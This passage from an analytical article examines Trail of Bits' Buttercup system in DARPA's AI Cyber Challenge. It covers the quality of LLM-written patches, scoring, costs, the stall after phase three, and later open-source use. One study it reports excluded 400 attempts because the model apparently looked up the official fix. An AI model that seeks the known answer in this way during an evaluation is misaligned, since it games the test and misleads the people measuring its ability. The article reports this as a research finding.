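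Other patches were less obviously wrong. One changed relative links in an archive to absolute ones, when it should only have checked where they led. Another removed a call that frees memory, which stopped the crash but caused a memory leak.

Some finalists added checks to catch weak patches. Shellphish fuzzed each patched program for five minutes and had an LLM judge the fix, neither of which Buttercup did. All 11 of Shellphish's counted patches were correct, but Zhang and colleagues caution that strict filtering and the particular challenges it patched may explain that record.

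### Newer coding agents

Team Atlanta repeated the laboratory test with models available in February 2026. It tried ten combinations of coding tool and model on the 63 crashes, with default settings and up to three attempts per crash, and its members read all 630 resulting patches. The best combination correctly fixed about 45 vulnerabilities, compared with 33 for Claude Code with the 2025 model. About 20% of its passing patches were still wrong, compared with around 40% for the least reliable combination. Each combination ran only once, so small differences between them mean little.

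The choice of model mattered more than the tool built around it, which weakens the case for a hand-built workflow like Buttercup's. Brown acknowledged in the podcast that newer reasoning models break down large problems by themselves.

The team sorted the 145 wrong patches by type, with some in more than one category. In the largest category, 55 patches changed the program's normal behavior. Thirty-eight patches treated a symptom, for example by enlarging a buffer when its size had been calculated wrongly, and 28 added a check that was too weak. On difficult cases, an LLM that compared several agents' patches and picked one usually did better than any single agent, and three candidates were enough to get most of the benefit.

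Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password-manager company 1Password got much worse results on harder bugs in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*. They chose six serious vulnerabilities disclosed between March and May 2026, including flaws in Chrome and the Linux kernel. Each needed changes in several files, functions or code paths. ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each made 540 attempts to patch each vulnerability, under three working arrangements and nine prompts, some of which contained false information.

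1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) excluded 400 of its 6,480 attempts because the model appeared to have looked for the official fix. Of the rest, 26.0% fixed the vulnerability cleanly, and another 20.1% fixed it but changed unrelated behaviour. The remaining 53.9% left the vulnerability open, added a new one, or both.

These rates are weak evidence of how often the models would fail on ordinary bugs. The researchers picked difficult cases, and the two models graded the patches, while human reviewers looked at disagreements. In an October 2026 update to the study, the researchers also acknowledged criticism that its working constraints may have held the models back. Team Atlanta's crashes were easier on the whole, and every agent received a working PoV.

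The effect of false information is more directly relevant to Buttercup, because its patch writer depends on another agent for guidance about the vulnerability and its fix. The models produced clean patches 31% of the time when this guidance was correct, and 15% of the time when it gave a wrong root cause or a wrong direction for the fix.

Many of the patches that closed the vulnerability were also fragile. 1Password found that more than a third of them blocked the route to a dangerous operation but left the operation itself in place. In Spring AI, a Java framework, both models often filtered certain characters out of the user's input, although replacing the component that could execute that input would have been safer. Either fix would pass a test that replays the original PoV.

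## Score, spending and the open-source release

Buttercup came second in the final with 219.4 points. Team Atlanta won with 392.8, nearly 80% more, and Theori came third with 210.7. Zhang and colleagues give the points for each type of submission.

| Submission | Team Atlanta | Trail of Bits | Theori |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoVs | 79.6 | 52.4 | 54.3 |
| Patches | 171.0 | 100.9 | 101.6 |
| SARIF judgements | 6.0 | 1.0 | 4.9 |
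| Bundles | 136.2 | 65.1 | 49.8 |
| Total | 392.8 | 219.4 | 210.7 |

Three quarters of Buttercup's points came from patches and bundles. C challenges brought in 155.6 points and Java challenges 63.8.

Team Atlanta led Buttercup because it submitted more correct PoVs (43 to 28) and more correct patches (31 to 19). Both teams averaged about 1.9 of a possible 2 points per correct PoV. For each correct patch, Team Atlanta averaged 5.5 of a possible 6 points and Buttercup averaged 5.3. Under the contest's time formula, an average of 5.3 means Buttercup typically submitted its patches with about three quarters of the allowed time left. Trail of Bits reported that Buttercup scored less than five minutes into one task.

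Buttercup, like every other finalist, also found at least one vulnerability that the organisers had not planted. Together the seven systems found 25 such vulnerabilities in 10 projects and patched 12.

### Why accuracy decided second place

Before penalties for inaccurate submissions, Theori led Buttercup by about 227.0 points to 220.0. Theori then lost 16.3 points and Buttercup lost 0.6, which put Buttercup second and Theori third. With a penalty below 7.6 points, Theori would have finished second and won $1.5 million more.

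DARPA applied the accuracy multiplier to each challenge separately, so a burst of bad submissions could sharply lower the score on one challenge without affecting the others. A system that gets 2 of 20 submissions right on a challenge keeps about a third of its points there. Most of Theori's errors came in such bursts. Across the round, 62% of its PoVs were correct, compared with 90% of Buttercup's.

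In its August 2025 announcement, before it had seen the scoring data, Trail of Bits credited Buttercup's accurate bundling of PoVs with correct patches and called this a likely "determining factor" in its second place. The scores support that explanation. Buttercup beat Theori by 15.3 points on bundles and trailed by 6.5 across the other three categories. The category scores already include the penalties, however, so adding the bundle lead to the penalty gap would count some points twice.

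In its slides, Trail of Bits also listed "Scoring well across all tasks" as a key to success. Buttercup did so on three of the four tasks, but it judged only one of the 13 SARIF reports. It marked a report as valid if the report matched one of Buttercup's own PoVs and otherwise submitted nothing, so it could never identify an invalid report. Team Atlanta followed the same rule and still submitted eight judgements, so Buttercup's mid-contest stall probably explains part of the shortfall. 42-b3yond-6ug asked an LLM to judge the reports, got 10 of the 13 right and earned 9.7 points. That was 8.7 points more than Buttercup earned, a gap equal to Buttercup's final margin over Theori.

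### The stall after phase three

The organisers released the challenges in seven phases. Buttercup's score stopped rising after the third and Theori's after the fourth, while Team Atlanta scored in all seven. Zhang and colleagues conclude that stability explains most of the gap between the finalists.

They suspect that a Wireshark challenge in the third phase stopped both systems. Wireshark compiled into 47 harnesses of about 20.9 GB each, or roughly 1 TB in total. A system that doesn't manage disk space carefully can crash when its disks fill up. Buttercup builds each project several times, so it may have needed more space still.

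This remains a hypothesis. Each team chose which logs to send the organisers, and those logs don't show why Buttercup stopped scoring. The timing fits, but Theori's system kept scoring for another phase, and its logs point to another possible cause: during phase three, it was still making LLM calls for phase-one challenges, apparently because it had failed to clean up after them. Lacrosse published a post-mortem that traced its collapse to a scheduler machine running out of memory.

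Trail of Bits could probably settle the matter for Buttercup, but its slides from the day after the awards do not mention a stall. The firm also promised more posts analysing the results, but in June 2026 the prize announcement was still the newest entry in its blog's contest category.

Buttercup finished second despite having stopped scoring so early, partly because its competitors had failures too. 42-b3yond-6ug outscored Buttercup on PoVs but lost most of its patch points to a submission bug. With Buttercup's patch and bundle scores in place of its own, it would have finished second with about 246 points. Shellphish set its LLM budget incorrectly. Even Team Atlanta's system failed silently on every challenge from Apache POI, a Java library for Office files.

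Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably ran plain fuzzing and a simple patching agent would have finished in the top three. In their lab tests, fuzzing alone found more vulnerabilities than Buttercup did, and Claude Code correctly patched more. The comparison favors the simple methods, because the patcher was given working PoVs and the tests didn't require scheduling dozens of jobs at once. It still suggests that Buttercup lost more points to the stall than to any weakness in its techniques.

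### Was Buttercup cheap?

Trail of Bits presented Buttercup's cost as proof that finding and patching vulnerabilities automatically doesn't need huge investments in infrastructure. It published a table of what each team spent during the scored round, leaving out Lacrosse, which scored only 9.6 points.

| Team | Compute | LLMs | Total | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | $73,900 | $29,400 | $103,300 | $263 |
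| Trail of Bits | $18,500 | $21,100 | $39,600 | $181 |
| Theori | $20,300 | $11,500 | $31,800 | $151 |
| Fuzzing Brain | $63,200 | $12,200 | $75,400 | $490 |
| Shellphish | $54,900 | $2,900 | $57,800 | $425 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | $38,700 | $1,100 | $39,800 | $379 |

Buttercup's cost per point was low for the final, although Theori's was lower. The saving came entirely from compute. Trail of Bits had the second-highest LLM bill and was the only finalist to spend more on LLMs than on compute. Its LLM cost per point was about $96, the highest of the seven teams, compared with about $75 for Team Atlanta and about $55 for Theori.

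Buttercup's LLM spending was surprisingly high for a team that avoided high-end reasoning models. The total was high because the system made more than 100,000 LLM requests, at an average cost of at most 21 cents each.

Buttercup's low compute bill, 22% of its budget, is harder to interpret. The scoring rules gave no credit for unspent budget. If its machines sat idle or shut down after the stall, it saved some of that money by doing less work. A run through all seven phases would have cost more and scored more, but the cost per point is unknown.

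The table also covers only the scored round. DARPA had given Trail of Bits $1 million before the semifinal, and each finalist received another $2 million to improve its system for the final. Buttercup spent about $2,100 per correct patch, excluding development costs.

The firm's announcement also called LLMs "money well-spent", because the two highest-scoring teams had spent the most on them. Zhang and colleagues found that the ranking by LLM spending matched the final ranking, except that Theori and Fuzzing Brain were swapped. But a system that keeps running will both spend more and score more, so the match is weak evidence of how much extra LLM spending would raise a team's score. Theori came within nine points of Buttercup with about half the LLM spending.

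### Which models did the work?

Although the patcher's preferred model was OpenAI's GPT-4.1, about $20,600 of Buttercup's LLM spending went to Anthropic and only $600 to OpenAI.

The most likely explanation is that patching was cheap and most of the money went to writing inputs for the fuzzers and to the costly direct search for vulnerabilities. In laboratory tests by Zhang and colleagues, two agents each worked through all 63 vulnerabilities three times, for $120 and $222 in LLM fees. At those prices, $600 could have paid for most or all of Buttercup's patching.

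Buttercup's patcher could also call Anthropic's Claude models, so it may account for some of the spending on Anthropic. Neither the firm nor the researchers break down spending by component, so the split by provider can't show which model wrote the 19 successful patches.

### What Brown took from the final

In the podcast interview with OpenSSF, Brown recalled having expected the contest to rely too heavily on AI and disappoint, but LLMs did better than Brown expected at the tasks the team gave them.

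Brown also felt vindicated about the early design decisions to build tools into the LLM's workflow and to divide patching among several agents. Both approaches were unusual when the project began but standard by the end.

The contest results give less support to the idea that experts must divide up the problem for the LLM. Theori gave its agents much more freedom, scored more than Buttercup before penalties and spent less. It lost points for submitting too many bad answers, but stricter submission rules might have prevented this without changing how the agents worked.

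### Three versions of the code

DARPA required the finalists to publish their code. Trail of Bits released three versions of Buttercup in August 2025: the semifinal system, the final system and a standalone version for general use. The two contest versions are mainly useful as a record of what competed, because they depend on DARPA infrastructure that has since shut down and the firm does not maintain them.

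The team built the standalone version in the month between submitting its final code and the DEF CON conference. It needs at least 8 processor cores, 16 GB of memory, 100 GB of free disk space and an account with at least one LLM provider. It works best on Linux machines with x86-64 processors. Users can set a limit on LLM spending, and organisations can scale it up to many machines.

New users can try Buttercup on a copy of libpng, an image library, in which the developers have planted a vulnerability. Trail of Bits says the system finds and patches the vulnerability in under ten minutes. Brown said $100 of LLM credit was enough to run the demonstration.

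Finding a planted bug in a prepared project is an easy test. *Buttercup Cyber Reasoning System (CRS)*, the Trail of Bits guide that accompanies the code, limits Buttercup to C and Java projects that are compatible with OSS-Fuzz, build successfully and already have harnesses. Someone with an ordinary C program would first have to write the harnesses and build files. *Buttercup*, Trail of Bits' web page for the project, advertises "many languages", but the guide lists only C and Java.

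A laptop also searches far more slowly than the contest system did. Eight cores would need up to 12 hours per harness to match the laboratory fuzzing by Zhang and colleagues. Repositories in the final averaged about a dozen harnesses, so a project could take roughly six days. The organisers' build of Wireshark would need ten times the minimum disk space.

The code is free to use under the AGPL-3.0 licence, according to *Buttercup (CRS)*, a page in the software directory AlternativeTo. Anyone who distributes a modified version, or offers one over a network, must share its source code.

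### Upkeep and use since the contest

Brown said Trail of Bits would keep "a pretty significant portion" of its $3 million prize for maintenance, but did not name a sum. About a month after the release, the team had made quite a few updates and accepted some tiny contributions from outsiders.

Work on Buttercup continued into 2026. In late April, SourcePulse's *buttercup by trailofbits*, a page that tracks the repository's activity, showed a commit from the previous five days and eight pull requests in a month. By then about 1,500 people had starred the project on GitHub, up from about 1,250 at the time of the podcast. In May, Chin and colleagues counted only two of the seven finalists' codebases as active, and Buttercup's record suggests it was one of them. The April figures are the latest evidence of upkeep, so it is uncertain whether the project is still maintained in late 2026.

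The repository's stars and commits are evidence of interest and maintenance, but not that anyone has used Buttercup to fix a vulnerability. There is also no public evidence that it has found a new bug in a real project since the contest. In June 2026 its web page listed contest results, talks and press coverage, but no later discoveries. DARPA and ARPA-H had offered each team $200,000 to integrate its system into critical software, but the page doesn't name any software that uses Buttercup.

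Companies may have run Buttercup privately on their own code, which would leave no public trace. Other finalists' systems do have a public record. The Fuzzing Brain team's site lists 62 vulnerabilities that the team reported to open-source maintainers, who confirmed 43 and fixed 36.

### The seed generator in OSS-CRS

The OSS-CRS framework offers another way to use the finalists' systems. Chin and colleagues, most of them at Georgia Tech, where Team Atlanta is based, built it because they found those systems largely unusable outside the original teams. Each team had written its own infrastructure, tied it to the contest's cloud and combined its techniques so tightly that outsiders couldn't extract one part. Buttercup's standalone version already ran without that cloud, but its parts were still hard to separate.

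An OSS-CRS user lists the systems to run in one configuration file and gives each a share of the processor cores, memory and LLM budget. The framework prepares the systems, compiles the target project and runs the systems together. Each system saves its seeds, PoVs and patches in its own folder. OSS-CRS copies them to a shared folder, removes exact duplicates and makes them available to the other systems. Buttercup's seed generator could therefore supply seeds to another team's fuzzer without the two programs communicating directly.

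The March 2026 paper tested this only on Team Atlanta's system. The system found 10 previously unknown bugs in eight open-source projects, using 16 cores, 24 hours and $50 of LLM credit per project. Maintainers had fixed three and confirmed one at the time of writing. This shows that contest techniques can work on a single machine, but it is not evidence about Buttercup.

By May, OpenSSF's registry had 39 entries, including Buttercup's seed generator but not its patcher. The registry lists no results for the generator, and no published study shows what the generator has found there. Five of the eight individual bug-fixing entries are general coding agents, such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In the second quarter of the year, OpenSSF (2026) accepted OSS-CRS into its Sandbox stage, which is for young projects.

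### Trail of Bits' newer tools

Trail of Bits has since found many bugs in real software. Its account of this work, *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), describes a bug-fixing drive with OpenAI in which the firm's engineers used Codex and the model GPT-5.5-Cyber. The post does not mention Buttercup.

In one case, the engineers asked GPT-5.5-Cyber to find remotely exploitable bugs in a heavily reviewed C library, without telling it how. In under a day, the model set up sanitizer builds, a seed corpus and harnesses for a dozen entry points. The firm estimated that one of its fuzzing experts would have needed two to three weeks. Buttercup's own search uses largely the same components, but here the LLM chose the method and wrote the harnesses.

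The firm was describing a partner's product, and its experts still directed the work and checked the findings. It concluded that the harder work was no longer finding bugs but confirming them, judging their severity and writing patches that maintainers would accept. By August 2026, Trail of Bits had counted 2,036 potential bugs reported through the drive, including reports that reviewers later closed, and 466 merged fixes.
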